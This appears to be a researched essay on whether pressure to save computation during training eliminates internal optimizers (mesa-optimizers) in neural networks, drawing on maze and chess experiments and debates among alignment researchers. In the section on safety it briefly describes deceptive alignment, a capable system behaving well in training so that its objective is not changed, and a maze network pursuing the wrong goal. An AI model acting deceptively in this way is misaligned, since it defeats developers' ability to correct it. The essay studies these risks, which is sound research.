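# Whether Efficiency Pressure in Training Removes Internal Optimizers from AI Systems

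## What an internal optimizer is and what efficiency pressure means

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, until its outputs score well on some measure. The score depends only on the outputs, so it doesn't specify how the network should produce them. A network may search for a good answer every time it runs, or it may apply rules of thumb it learned during training. Some AI safety researchers claim that pressure to save computation makes networks search less and rely more on stored rules, much as practice turns a person's deliberate steps into habit.

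A network could learn to find routes through mazes in different ways. If training used only one maze, the weights could store the directions to the exit. If training used many similar mazes, the weights could instead store rules that work often enough to score well, such as "at a T-junction, turn towards the side the exit is on". Or the network could solve each maze from scratch by tracing several routes from the entrance, measuring them and giving the shortest one that reaches the exit.

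In all three cases, the training procedure is the *base optimizer*. This is usually gradient descent, which changes the weights in many small steps, each in a direction that improves the score. A network that searches each maze afresh is also an optimizer, called an *internal optimizer* or mesa-optimizer (from a Greek word for "below", as the opposite of "meta"). A turning rule is a *heuristic*, which maps a recognised situation to a response without comparing alternatives. Turning rules and the stored route are both *precomputation*, work that training does once and leaves in the weights so that the network doesn't have to do it at run time. To "compile" search away means to replace it with precomputation.

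### Structure and behaviour

The usual definition comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019). (Earlier writers used "inner optimizer" and "optimization daemon" for much the same idea, according to Rice, Bensinger and Bloom in *Mesa-Optimization*.) A system counts as an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". The definition depends on the algorithm the system runs, so its behaviour, however purposeful it looks, can't settle whether it is an optimizer. The paper gives the example of a bottle cap, which was designed by an optimizer (a person) and keeps water in a bottle very reliably, but runs no optimization itself.

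Trained networks can be like bottle caps in this respect. In an interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger discussed OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It appeared to be trying to win, but he guessed that it had no very coherent internal objective, only a large collection of heuristics that gradient descent had selected because they won games.

Hubinger defines an internal optimizer by its structure because behaviour in training cannot show whether a network is one. A network that searches and a network full of heuristics may give identical answers on every training maze but different answers on an unfamiliar one. However, nobody can apply this definition without examining a network's internals. Hubinger and colleagues conceded that it would be hard to tell whether a given network was an optimizer, because tools for reading networks were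 limited and the term had no fully precise meaning.

### Two senses of "search"

The definition depends on the word "search", which people use in a narrow and a broad sense. In the narrow sense, search means generating many candidates, scoring them and returning the best. *Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) calls this "selection" and contrasts it with "control", where a system uses feedback to steer along a single path and never tries the alternatives. Thermostats and heat-seeking missiles are controllers. A chess program is a controller with selection inside it, since it plays one game but examines many moves along the way. Demski pointed out that the 2019 definition covers selection but not control.

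In the broad sense, the method doesn't matter. *What's General-Purpose Search, And Why Might We Expect To See It* (johnswentworth, 2022) defines general-purpose search as anything that takes a problem or goal from a fairly wide range and returns a plan for it. Its example is a person planning a trip to the grocery store, who looks for a gap in the calendar and then picks a shop near wherever they will be at that time, without comparing complete plans. Oliver Sourbut objected in the comments that this definition is too broad, because it seems to include procedures like inverting a matrix to fit a line to data, where a formula gives the answer directly.

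A real maze solver falls between the two senses. Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024), in *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, studied a small network that can apply the same layers repeatedly. It was trained on 9-by-9 mazes, but with 3,000 repetitions it solved every larger test maze of the same type, up to 99 by 99. Its outputs closely resembled those of dead-end filling, an algorithm that blocks off every dead end, then every new dead end this creates, until only the corridor from start to finish is left. The two agreed on 98.8 percent of about 143,000 test mazes, and the network failed in the same way as the algorithm when a maze contained loops. But when the start square had more than one opening, the network's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 100 to 72 percent, although dead-end filling would still have solved them.

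Dead-end filling doesn't compare or score routes, so it isn't search in the narrow sense, and a network running it would not be an internal optimizer under the 2019 definition. But it comes close to the broad sense, though only for one kind of problem, because it solves each maze at run time, for any start and finish, rather than recalling a stored answer.

Some of the disagreement about efficiency comes from this choice of meaning. Ivan Vendrov argued that gradient descent does not favour inner search, taking search to be "enumerating possible actions and evaluating their consequences", which takes a lot of computation. johnswentworth agreed that such enumeration is wasteful but said it was never what he meant. Vendrov then accepted that there was a strong argument for expecting something like A*, a standard route-finding algorithm that explores the most promising paths first. He still rejected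 the argument that training favours search because search is compact, and agreeing on a definition would not settle that factual dispute.

### Why it matters for safety

An internal optimizer scores its candidates by some objective, which may not be the one the developers trained for, because the two only have to agree on the training data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) notes that this problem can arise wherever gradient descent trains a flexible model, including one that predicts the next word. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023) examined a network trained on mazes where the target, a piece of cheese, was always near the top-right corner. In about 5,000 new mazes where the routes to the cheese and the corner diverged, the network reached the cheese only about 71 percent of the time and often headed for the corner instead.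 A bad heuristic could produce this mistake without any search, but an internal optimizer could also work out effective new ways to pursue the wrong objective in situations unlike any in training. Hubinger and colleagues also describe a more extreme case, deceptive alignment, in which a capable system behaves well during training so that training will not alter its objective. If efficiency pressure removed internal optimizers, it would remove these routes to harm, though Demski thought a powerful controller might be severely misaligned even without search.

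### Which cost?

"Efficiency pressure" covers anything in training that favours solutions that use less of some resource. People use the phrase to refer to at least five different resources, and the pressures to save them do not all push in the same direction.

The most direct form of efficiency pressure is on *run time*, the computation a network uses on each input. A developer can apply it by adding a time penalty to the training objective. In *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, Graves (2016) built networks that could take a variable number of steps before answering, and trained them to minimise L + τP, where L is the ordinary error, P is roughly the number of steps and τ is the weight given to the penalty. Graves wrote that without such a limit, a network will tend to "ponder" each input for as long as possible. The right value of τ was hard to find. On a test that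 asked whether a string held an odd or even number of ones, networks with lower penalties learned faster and more accurately. Hubinger and colleagues hypothesised that a time penalty would work against internal optimizers.

Most networks are trained without that penalty and have a *fixed compute budget* instead. A *forward pass* is one run of a network from input to output. In a transformer, the design behind most language models, each pass goes through a set number of layers in order. Producing one token (a word or a piece of one) normally takes one forward pass. As *One Size Does Not Fit All* (Kaplan, 2026) points out, the word "the" in a stock phrase therefore takes exactly as much computation as the last digit of a calculation. Ordinary training does not reward finishing early. If a 28-layer model has computed its answer by layer 10, the other 18 layers still run and the score is the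 same.

A fixed compute budget still limits search. An algorithm that needs more sequential steps than the network has layers cannot run in a single pass, even if its description is short. *Searching for Search* (2022) adds that a transformer's layers do not share weights, so if a search uses a subroutine at five points, for example to judge how good a position is, the network has to learn that subroutine five times.

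Giving a network the option of stopping early does not by itself create pressure to stop. Wu, Heo and Tan (2026), in *Do Halting Heads Really Save Compute in Looped Language Models?*, trained models that run each token through the same block of layers up to eight times, with a small component added to estimate when to stop. With one common training method, the component predicted an average of under four rounds, but tokens ran for more than seven and a half under the standard stopping rule. A different method reduced this to about three, but only with a strong penalty favouring early stops. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports a more favourable result: a stopping component trained with no preference for early stops performed better than a fixed number of rounds with the same average computation. Wu and colleagues found that most of that saving disappears when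 a computer processes many sequences together, because the whole batch waits for its slowest token. On this evidence, a network will often use spare rounds unless training penalises each one.

Many training procedures also penalize *weight size* through weight decay, which is in effect a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Smaller weights don't directly make a model faster, since a computer takes as long to multiply by a small number as by a large one.

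*Description length* is the length of the shortest program that specifies a behaviour, however long that program takes to run. Pressure to reduce it can favour search. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a training set containing one long, complicated maze. A general procedure for solving any maze has a shorter description than a list of every turn in this one, so a base optimizer that strongly preferred short programs might produce a solver for all mazes after training on only one.

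Whether gradient descent has any such preference is unsettled. In the comments on johnswentworth's essay, Vendrov argued that weight decay selects for small weights, which is not the same as selecting for short programs. Lucius Bushnaq replied that he had some mathematics hinting that the two might be nearly equivalent. If Bushnaq is right, weight decay, which is very common in training, pushes towards search; otherwise it gives no reason to expect search.

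Finally, developers can penalize the number of *tokens of written reasoning*, which is free to vary. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering. Each token takes another forward pass, so a longer chain lets the model do more sequential computation than its layers alone allow. In one experiment in *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026), a small model earned a reward for a correct answer minus 0.005 for every token it wrote. On a set of school mathematics problems, its average response shrank from 78.4 tokens to 29.4, and its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 35.6 percent. The penalty shortened the written reasoning, but the model did not replace it with equally good stored responses.

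### Three possible outcomes

If training favours more efficient solutions, by whichever measure, search may never form. Simple rules are enough for perfect play at tic-tac-toe, so a network that has learned them gains nothing by searching. Search may also fail to form on harder games, because gradient descent works through small improvements. Hubinger and colleagues point out that much of a search procedure may have to be in place before it improves the score at all. Heuristics that improve the score immediately could develop first and take its place.

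Alternatively, search may *form and later be replaced*. A network would compare routes at first, then come to rely on stored responses as the same kinds of junction kept recurring. This is the only outcome in which efficiency pressure literally removes an internal optimizer, and the one that resembles what happens when people practice a skill. The finished network might look just like one in which search never formed, so telling them apart requires examining the network at several points during training.

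Or search may survive in a form that uses less computation. A maze solver can ignore the walls when estimating its distance to the exit, and first explore the corridors that reduce that distance. It can also store solutions to recurring stretches of maze. Johnswentworth's account of efficient search describes both tricks, which use precomputation to speed up search without replacing it. Hubinger suggested that people may work similarly when Daniel Filan asked him in an interview whether someone acting on autopilot still counts as an internal optimizer. Hubinger said that comparing many options before every movement would take far too much computation, but a person might run on heuristics most of the time and use careful search to revise them. He still counted people as internal optimizers, though not typical ones. A network built like that would use little computation on most inputs but would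 still have its own objective.

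## Why a cost on computation should favour stored heuristics

The claim that penalizing computation removes search goes back to a short passage in the 2019 paper by Hubinger and colleagues. They treated optimization as work that can happen either in training or at run time. For a network to do well, something has to narrow a huge set of possible behaviours down to the few that score well. They measured this work in bits. Each bit halves the set, so picking one behaviour out of 1,024 takes ten bits. The base optimizer (the training algorithm) can do the narrowing itself by adjusting the weights until the network responds well. Or it can produce an internal optimizer, a network that does the narrowing at run time, separately for each input, which makes the internal optimizer a "delegation of optimization work".

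Delegating search to the trained network uses computation at run time. A network that compares ten routes must repeat that work in every maze, while a stored rule needs hardly any computation after training. If the training objective includes a time penalty, each step of search worsens the score, so weights that give the same answer in fewer steps score better. The objective doesn't count the computation used in training, so moving work from run time into training lowers the penalty without adding another. Hubinger and colleagues concluded that a time penalty would probably lead the base optimizer to precompute heuristics.

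This argument only works if the stored rules perform about as well as the search they replace. Otherwise, training trades accuracy against time, and the result depends on the size of the penalty. The 2019 paper contains no experiment on the question and labels a stricter conjecture, about minimal circuits, as speculative.

They expected training to favour heuristics even without a penalty on computation, though less strongly. Developers used vastly more computation to train a typical model than to run it, so it made sense for training to do most of the optimization and produce a network of well-tuned heuristics. They made an exception for board games. The best programs for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, which follows possible moves, then the replies to them, and so on. They thought an ordinary network trained to play chess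 well would plausibly have to learn something like a tree search of its own.

### Short descriptions push the other way

Hubinger and colleagues paired this hypothesis with a claim about description length, which they illustrated with the single long maze. Suppose, for illustration, that the route passes 10,000 junctions, with two ways on from each. A list of the turns takes 10,000 bits, or 1,250 bytes, while a program that solves mazes of any size might fit into 500 bytes. Pressure for short descriptions then favours the solver. A time penalty favours the list, because following it takes one lookup per junction, while the solver may have to explore most of the maze. If the route had only 1,000 junctions, the list would take 125 bytes, and both pressures would favour it.

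The same reasoning applies to chess, where one general strategy, tree search guided by heuristics, works from an enormous number of positions. It doesn't apply to a network that has to learn random labels, because there is no general procedure to find. Hubinger and colleagues expected almost every base optimizer to have some bias towards simplicity, whether from penalties on the weights, limits on the network's size or neural networks' tendency to fit simple functions. They were less sure how strongly realistic training methods would favour internal optimizers as a result.

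### Search under a fixed budget

Ivan Vendrov disputed the description-length claim in *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* (2022). He suggested that description length, which ignores run time, seems natural to programmers because their time costs more than the computer's. They therefore look for the shortest program that solves the problem exactly, which is usually some form of search. His extreme example was bogosort, which shuffles a list until it happens to be in order. It is probably the shortest sorting program, but in practice it would never finish sorting a pack of cards.

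Developers fix how much computation a network will use before gradient descent begins. Vendrov described a network with at most 50 serial steps, 100 million multiplications and additions in each step, and 100 kilobytes of memory for intermediate results. Training adjusts the weights to give the best approximate answer within those limits. A network that searches has to divide its computation among the options it examines. If this one examined 1,000 chess positions in parallel, each would get 100,000 operations per step, and the network would judge each one far more crudely than if it used all its computation on the current position. Search helps only if examining the extra positions makes up for the cruder judgement.

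This argument does not depend on a time penalty, so it is relevant to far more networks than the 2019 hypothesis. The disadvantage of search here is that it uses computation that could have run a better direct policy. The argument is weaker in one respect, because it does not imply that training favours leaving computation unused. A search that fits the budget and improves the score can therefore remain.

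Vendrov's own exceptions included randomised mazes, which have few regularities for a heuristic to exploit. A network loses little or nothing by searching in them, so even a slight bias towards simple programs could lead training to favour search. Another exception was evolution, because genes specify the brain indirectly, through a much narrower channel than the direct adjustment of every weight, and this favours compact designs. Vendrov thought future training methods might have a similar bottleneck, for instance if a great many computers trained one model over slow connections.

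His argument also does not count against control. Gradient descent might well produce a network that steers towards a goal through feedback, perhaps with many thermostat-like loops arranged in a hierarchy. Vendrov guessed that, at a given level of ability, search is more likely than control to fail catastrophically in new situations, but he allowed that both could be lethal at the limit of capability.

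One commenter asked what an algorithm as capable as a person would look like if it did no search. Vendrov admitted that he had done little more than point towards hierarchical control. He gave the example of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy game StarCraft II, which he thought very likely acts without weighing many possibilities. The board-game program AlphaZero, by contrast, examines tens of thousands of positions before it moves. But Vendrov had not examined AlphaStar's internals, so his claim about how it works was a guess.

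### Short descriptions or small weights

The argument that compactness favours search only works if training favours short descriptions. johnswentworth gave a reason to expect this that doesn't depend on weight decay. If a behaviour depends on only some of a network's weights, the rest can take any value. The fewer weights it depends on, the more settings of the network produce it, and the more likely training is to find one of them. For example, if a network has 1,000 weights that can each take two values, a behaviour that fixes 100 of them has 2^900 possible settings, while one that fixes 200 has only 2^800.

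Vendrov objected in the comments that, if this were right, developers should be able to compress GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights, by a factor of ten to a hundred, but that in practice performance collapsed after a factor of about two. Lucius Bushnaq saw no reason to expect a factor of ten, since a solution with half its directions free would already be very broad. He added that a free direction may be a combination of many weights, in which case developers can't use it to compress the model by deleting individual weights. Much smaller language models have since outperformed GPT-3, which weakens Vendrov's evidence a little further, although they were trained on different data and weren't required to reproduce GPT-3's behaviour.

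In the discussion under his post, Vendrov gave the mathematical counterexample of a network that consists of a single N-by-N matrix. In general, no description of what this network does is shorter than the N² numbers in the matrix. Some matrices behave more simply, such as those that map different inputs to the same output, but a randomly chosen matrix almost certainly isn't one of them. Vladimir Nesov, the commenter defending the volume argument, had already conceded that it fails if a description must reproduce a network's behaviour exactly. He was relying on coarser descriptions, which many slightly different networks would fit.

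Bushnaq's own mathematics, which he summarised under johnswentworth's essay, is about how flat the training loss is around a solution. In a broad flat region, many settings of the weights work almost equally well. He reported that the region is broader when the network computes fewer and smaller independent features. Penalizing weight size should restrict how much information passes between parts of the network, and so reduce the number of features. That is some kind of complexity measure, but Bushnaq wasn't sure that it was description length. Vendrov said that a rough equivalence between the two would be a crux for him.

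Even if Bushnaq were clearly right, the 2019 argument would not fully hold. A bias towards short descriptions could only favour programs that fit within the network's fixed number of layers, and those it favoured might not use search. Experiments on small networks have found that weight decay can replace memorised answers with a general algorithm, but a general algorithm can compute the answer directly, without comparing candidates.

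### Search that guides and reuses itself

The strongest reply to Vendrov came from johnswentworth, who disputed how much computation search needs. His example was a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle. An efficient route finder solves smaller problems, such as how best to get from Los Angeles to San Francisco or Sacramento, and builds on the results instead of measuring every complete route. Suppose the route has to pass through San Francisco and Portland, with ten possible roads for each of the three legs. That makes 1,000 complete routes, but the best of them consists of the best road on each leg, so examining 30 roads is enough.

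Each leg is the same kind of search problem as the whole journey, so one procedure can handle every leg if it accepts any start and any destination, a property johnswentworth called retargetability. A network that stored this procedure once and reused it would need a much shorter description than one that stored a separate method for each leg.

Efficient search also needs guidance about where to look, and johnswentworth argued that a general method can supply it. The method is to drop most of a problem's constraints, solve the easy problem that remains, and use its solution as a guide to the full one. For example, a maze solver can ignore the walls, and a route finder can ignore the roads. A search for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, guided by straight-line distance, tries Sacramento before Phoenix because Sacramento is closer to Seattle than Los Angeles is and Phoenix is farther away.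 The same heuristic helps with almost any pair of cities. He argued that heuristics tend to depend on the environment but much less on the goal, so a system can learn them once and use them for many plans.

Leon Lang wondered in the comments whether reducing a problem to smaller ones merely hides the trial and error inside them. For example, a website that lists nearby shops still has to search a database of shops. johnswentworth replied that trial and error scales very badly when many things can vary at once but works well enough once only a few can, so most of the useful work is in reducing the problem.

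The general recipe for heuristics moved Vendrov towards expecting something like A*, despite its computational overhead, and he added the point to the caveats on his own post. He thought the reuse of one procedure on subproblems was an even stronger reason, but only in recurrent networks, which apply the same weights repeatedly. The layers of an ordinary transformer don't share weights, so it would lose most of the saving in description length.

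Vendrov's caveat about recurrence covers less than it did in 2022, because looped language models reuse their layers, and so does any model that writes out a chain of thought. Hubinger and colleagues had noted that a network which can save intermediate results and return to them has more time to compute, which reduces the implicit penalty on slow algorithms. The caveat still applies to a standard transformer within a single forward pass.

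The two writers never agreed on which algorithms count as search. Vendrov placed algorithms on a scale by how many candidates they evaluate. A* often evaluates millions on realistic problems and a human problem solver perhaps a few dozen, while Gauss-Jordan elimination, a fixed procedure for solving linear equations, evaluates none. As its heuristics improve, an algorithm evaluates fewer candidates, and with perfect heuristics "you never even consider suboptimal actions". If he is right, efficiency pressure could reduce search gradually, and there might be no particular moment in training when the internal optimizer disappeared.

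### Direct and amortised optimization

Beren Millidge described a similar contrast in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, using terms from statistics. A direct optimizer takes each new input x and works out the answer y that minimises some loss L(x, y). An amortised optimizer does its optimizing beforehand. Training picks a single function f whose outputs match known good answers as closely as possible across a dataset, and the answer to x is then just f(x). The name refers to spreading the large initial computation over many later uses that each need little computation, so the average computation per answer falls as the function is used more.

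A commenter gave an example from language models. A developer who has a second model that scores answers can have the language model generate many answers to each question and keep the one with the highest score, which is direct optimization. The developer can instead use the scores to train the language model until its first answer tends to score well. This training takes a lot of computation, but afterwards the model generates only one answer per question. Direct optimization avoids the extra training but requires many answers for every question.

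Millidge thought direct and amortised optimizers would fail differently. A direct optimizer can behave in entirely new ways if it gets enough computation, whereas an amortised one depends on how well its function generalises from the training data. He also pointed out that amortised optimizers need far more data. A chess program with a tree search can start from the rules alone, but a network that maps positions straight to moves must be trained on millions of games. He expected advanced AI to combine the two but rely mostly on amortisation because it uses much less computation, although he said he was highly uncertain.

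Nearly all neural networks are amortised optimizers with respect to their training objective, because gradient descent sets their weights before anyone uses them. In Millidge's terms, a network becomes an internal optimizer when solving each problem directly is the best way to fit the training data, so a direct optimizer forms inside the function it learns. He thought current designs made a powerful direct optimizer difficult to build, because a forward pass has a fixed length and cannot loop or branch as a tree search does.

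A commenter argued that this was too confident, because nobody knows what a direct optimizer requires of a network's design, and feed-forward networks, in which information passes through the layers once, are a large and varied class. Millidge himself gave a possible example of optimization in such a network. Language models can learn to fit a straight-line relationship to examples in their input, and may do so by running several steps of something like gradient descent across their layers. A fixed number of layers therefore limits how many optimization steps a network can take but doesn't rule out optimization.

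It is less clear how much such a short run matters. In the comments on his post, Vendrov said he wouldn't call five steps of gradient descent over a billion numbers very "search-like", since whatever set up the starting point and the error signal would have done most of the optimization. On that view, a feed-forward network could contain a direct optimizer that contributes very little to the network's answers.

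### What tic-tac-toe and chess can store

The extreme case of precomputation is a table that stores the right answer for every situation. Tic-tac-toe has 5,478 legal positions. Four bits can identify any of the nine squares, so a table of best moves fits in less than three kilobytes. A program that searched every possible game from the empty board would have to examine 255,168 of them, so any penalty on run time favours the table.

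Tromp's *John's Chess Playground* estimates that chess has about 4.8 × 10^44 legal positions. Enthusiasts have built complete tables for positions with only a few pieces left. revoof's *7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete* puts the number of seven-piece positions at about 4.2 × 10^14 and the size of the tables at 18.4 terabytes, or roughly 0.35 bits per position. Generating them took five months on two machines, one of which ran 384 threads. At the same rate per position, a table for all of chess would need about 2 × 10^43 bytes, around 10^30 times as much as the seven-piece tables.

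That rate may be too low. Lichess' *Op1*, a partial table of eight-piece positions, uses 63 tebibytes for about 5 × 10^14 positions, or about 1.1 bits each, though it records a different measure of the distance to a win. It covers 1.3 percent of eight-piece positions, and Lichess describes the full set as "not on the horizon". A game begins with 32 pieces, and each piece added to the table multiplies the number of positions by almost a hundred.

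No network can play chess from a complete table. Exhaustive search is also infeasible, since by a common estimate it would have to evaluate about 10^123 positions from the start of the game. Any system that plays chess well must therefore use stored knowledge that applies to new positions, with or without some search.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a model can play chess from stored knowledge alone. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine that relies on search, to estimate the value of every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced 15.3 billion values and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the values. The largest could not simply have stored its training values, because they would fill about 13 gigabytes uncompressed,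 while its 270 million weights come to about 1.1 gigabytes at 32 bits each.

The network played at grandmaster level in fast online games against people, with an Elo rating of 2895. It also solved 95.4 percent of a set of chess puzzles, although only 1.33 percent of the puzzle positions had appeared in training. This is much like the amortisation Millidge described, including the millions of training games.

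The phrase "without search" needs some qualification. To choose a move, the surrounding program ran the network on each legal move, typically about 30, and picked the one with the highest predicted value. This is selection in Demski's sense, though it goes only one move deep and happens outside the network. Ratings and puzzle scores also don't show whether the network had learned something like a tree search internally, as Hubinger and colleagues had suggested a good chess network might.

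In a tournament among programs, the student was rated 2299, below the 2711 of the Stockfish version that had supplied its training values. Ruoss and colleagues also compared two other systems with and without tree search. AlphaZero's network rose from 1992 to 2470 when it could run 400 simulated lines of play per move, and the network of Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, rose from 2418 to 2858. At this scale, precomputation captured most of what search had found, but adding search still raised both networks' ratings by more than 400 points.

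Better networks haven't changed this so far. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a 191-million-weight network trained to imitate Leela Chess Zero and choose moves without tree search. The developers also used the new design in the full Leela engine, which does search, and those versions won several elite computer tournaments against fields that included Stockfish. Better stored judgement made the search more effective, as johnswentworth's account of heuristics would predict.

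Removing search might not remove its faults. Vendrov expected that AlphaZero's network did no search itself when run without its tree search, but noted that it had learned to imitate the results of search and so might generalise badly in similar ways. Heuristics learned from a search aimed at the wrong objective could lead to the same mistakes, even if no internal optimizer remained to work out new plans.

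Ratings reported in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) give an estimate of how much search a time penalty would remove. The project's final network rated 1,658 when it chose moves directly and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. The last tenfold increase in search added only 137 points, so the first 10,000 searches must have added about 1,456. If training subtracted 0.01 Elo points for each search, cutting the last 90,000 would reduce the penalty by 900 points and lose 137 points of strength. Cutting the first 10,000 as well would reduce the penalty by another 100 points and lose 1,456 points of strength. The penalty would have to reach about 0.15 points per search before playing with no search beat playing with 10,000, and even then a much shorter search would probably still add more Elo points than the penalty subtracted.

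Programmers wrote that search by hand, so gradient descent had no chance to remove it, and the calculation shows only what training would have an incentive to do. It supports a narrower conclusion than the 2019 hypothesis. Brute-force search is a poor use of computation under a time penalty or a fixed budget, and there is little reason to expect training to keep it where heuristics do nearly as well. A short search guided by good heuristics can survive a moderate penalty when a task has too many situations to store. Neither Vendrov's argument nor johnswentworth's reply settles whether gradient descent would build such a search in the first place.

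## Why varied and novel tasks should keep search worthwhile

Chess has too many positions to store a move for each one in a table, and many other tasks also present more situations than training can prepare for individually. Hubinger and colleagues thought that this variety makes training more likely to produce internal optimizers. A base optimizer has to find heuristics that work across all these situations, while a network that searches only has to find a good action for the situation it is in. The network can also search as soon as it meets a situation that never occurred in training, whereas the base optimizer can correct a bad heuristic only after the network has used it.

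Evolution illustrates why search should remain worthwhile when tasks are varied and novel. Plants mostly follow responses that evolution tuned directly, and these have to be simple because that tuning is spread over a huge range of conditions. Animals with nervous systems do some of the optimizing themselves, using information from their surroundings, so their behaviour can be much more complex. Humans can find good strategies even in environments unlike any their ancestors lived in.

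### Dividing training among many situations

The 2019 paper turned this argument into a formula. Suppose a task has N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. It can spend some of them on building a network that searches. If that network adds x bits of optimization in each situation when it runs, let f(x) be the number of training bits it takes to build. The other P − f(x) bits go into tuning the network's responses. Tuning for one situation doesn't help in another, so each gets only (P − f(x))/N bits, while search contributes all x bits in every situation. The total for each situation is

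(P − f(x))/N + x

and the model assumes that training picks the x that makes this as large as possible, without spending more than P.

If P stays fixed while N grows, the first term shrinks towards zero but the second doesn't. If each extra bit of search takes more training to build than the last, training should keep adding search until the next bit would take N training bits, because using those N bits for tuning would also add one bit to every situation. This condition doesn't depend on P, so as long as P is large enough to build the search, longer training adds tuning but doesn't change how much search is worthwhile.

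The paper gives no numbers, so these are invented for illustration. Let f(x) = 10x². At x bits, one more bit of search then takes about 20x training bits. This equals N, the number of kinds of situation, when x = N/20. The best network therefore adds one bit by searching when there are 20 kinds of situation and ten bits when there are 200. Those ten bits take 1,000 training bits to build. Using those 1,000 bits for tuning would add only five bits to each situation, five fewer than search adds.

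This choice of f(x) lets training build a search procedure a little at a time. That may be too favorable to search, since much of the procedure may have to be in place before it helps at all. Suppose it took another 2,000 training bits to get any search working. With 200 kinds of situation, that overhead would take ten bits of tuning from each, twice what search gains, so training would do better to build no search. With 400, the overhead would be five bits per situation and the gain would be ten. In this version, search becomes worth building only above about 283 kinds of situation, rather than increasing smoothly with variety.

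### Adding a time penalty

The formula does not account for the amount of run-time computation, although the paper notes that x must have some maximum because a network can only do so much computation. A blind search needs about 2^x trials to gain x bits, so ten bits take about 1,024 trials.

Now subtract a time penalty of 0.01 bits per trial, so that training maximises

(P − 10x²)/N + x − 0.01 × 2^x.

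The ten-bit search that was best for 200 kinds of situation now incurs a penalty of 10.24 bits, more than it contributes. The best x falls to about 5.9 bits, or roughly 60 trials. More variety can raise it only slightly, because each further bit doubles the number of trials. Even if N were so large that the training needed to build the search hardly mattered, the best x could not exceed about 7.2 bits. A penalty ten times smaller would raise that ceiling by only 3.3 bits.

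In this example, the time penalty works against search, as the 2019 hypothesis predicts, but it shortens the search without eliminating it. The penalty would have to exceed about 1.4 bits per trial to make even the first trials not worthwhile.

Better search heuristics raise the ceiling by reducing the number of trials a search needs. If heuristics ruled out enough bad candidates for a search to gain x bits in 2^(x/2) trials, the best search for 200 kinds of situation would gain about 9.2 bits in 24 trials, and the ceiling would rise from 7.2 bits to about 16.3. A network with good heuristics would therefore try fewer candidates than the blind searcher but get more of its performance from search.

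Training also has to produce those heuristics, which adds to f(x). The addition might be small if, as johnswentworth argued, the same heuristics serve many goals in one environment. He also thought a system that had already learned many general heuristics might improve very quickly once it acquired a general search procedure to use them.

### How much knowledge a search needs

The formula assumes that f(x) doesn't depend on N, on the grounds that an optimization procedure looks much the same in any environment. A commenter on *Conditions for Mesa-Optimization*, the version of the argument that Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues posted online, called this "blatantly false", saying it would hold only for something like AIXI, an idealised agent that needs unlimited computation, and not for humans. Training has to build what it learns about the environment into the optimizer, or the optimizer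 will repeat the work. Structure can also make a hard problem easy. No known method can quickly decide, in every case, whether a set of logical conditions can all be true together, but fast methods exist when each condition involves only two variables.

One of the paper's co-authors agreed that f(x) varies, but he expected environments to differ more in how much optimization they need than in how hard it is to build a network that can supply it. The paper now claims only that f(x) is "relatively independent" of the environment. The commenter had the opposite intuition "quite strongly", and the exchange ended without resolving the disagreement.

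Suppose that, in the example, each bit of search also needs c bits of special knowledge for every kind of situation, so that f(x) = 10x² + cNx. The best x is then (1 − c)N/20. If c is one half, the best search for 200 kinds of situation falls from ten bits to five. If c is one or more, search is never worth building, however varied the task, because the knowledge needed to guide it takes at least as much training as tuning the responses directly. johnswentworth's point about heuristics gives reason to expect a small c when one environment contains many goals, but much less reason when the environments themselves differ.

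Another commenter questioned the assumption that every situation needs its own policy. Developers usually pre-train a model on broad data so that it can learn a specific task from very few examples, and the commenter thought that having more tasks makes pre-training more worthwhile. GPT-2, an early language model, did well on many tasks using the same policy of predicting the next word. If situations share a policy, they should count as one in N. A million mazes might count as a single situation if dead-end filling, which doesn't compare candidates, solves them all.

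N is also hard to determine for a real task. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledged in a footnote that an environment can vary in its details while its broad features stay the same, or can fall into two very different categories with no variety within either. They suggested holding variety constant at every level except one. That works in a thought experiment, and researchers who train small networks can vary the number of tasks directly. But nobody can easily count the distinct policies that a large collection of text requires.

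If the formula is roughly right, developers could make internal optimizers less likely by training each system on a narrow range of tasks. The paper suggested building many separate AI services that together could do the work of one general system. Developers of general-purpose language models instead train a single system on a wide range of tasks.

### Whether heuristics can reach any level of performance

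In the same comment thread, a sceptic disputed the paper's suggestion that a network would have to learn something like a tree search to play chess well. The sceptic argued that, given enough time and memory, a network could become a lookup table that stored the best move in every position. Hubinger and colleagues responded by adding a footnote that limited their claim to reasonable amounts of computation.

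The sceptic also disagreed with the spirit of the claim. A large enough network with enough training, using perhaps all the computing resources in the world at the time, could become "a very large bundle of learned heuristics" that played chess well. AlphaZero's network might already play well without its tree search. Adding a small hand-written search could always improve such a network, so the sceptic expected the best program at any level of computation to combine the two.

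A co-author replied that he believed AlphaZero without tree search played at about the level of an International Master, the title below grandmaster. He suspected that the network was already doing some search internally and would have to do more to match the full program. He saw the disagreement as one of degree, since a program can do fairly well with heuristics alone, better with some search, and better still with more.

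The sceptic accepted this but was making a stronger claim, that "just heuristics" could reach any level of performance, even if adding search would improve the result further. The sceptic also predicted that if the existing network did contain something like a tree search, a larger network trained the same way would no longer search.

The chess network that Ruoss and colleagues trained supports part of the sceptic's case, since it reached grandmaster level without a hand-written tree search. But to test the prediction about larger networks, researchers would have to train networks of several sizes in the same way and look for search inside each.

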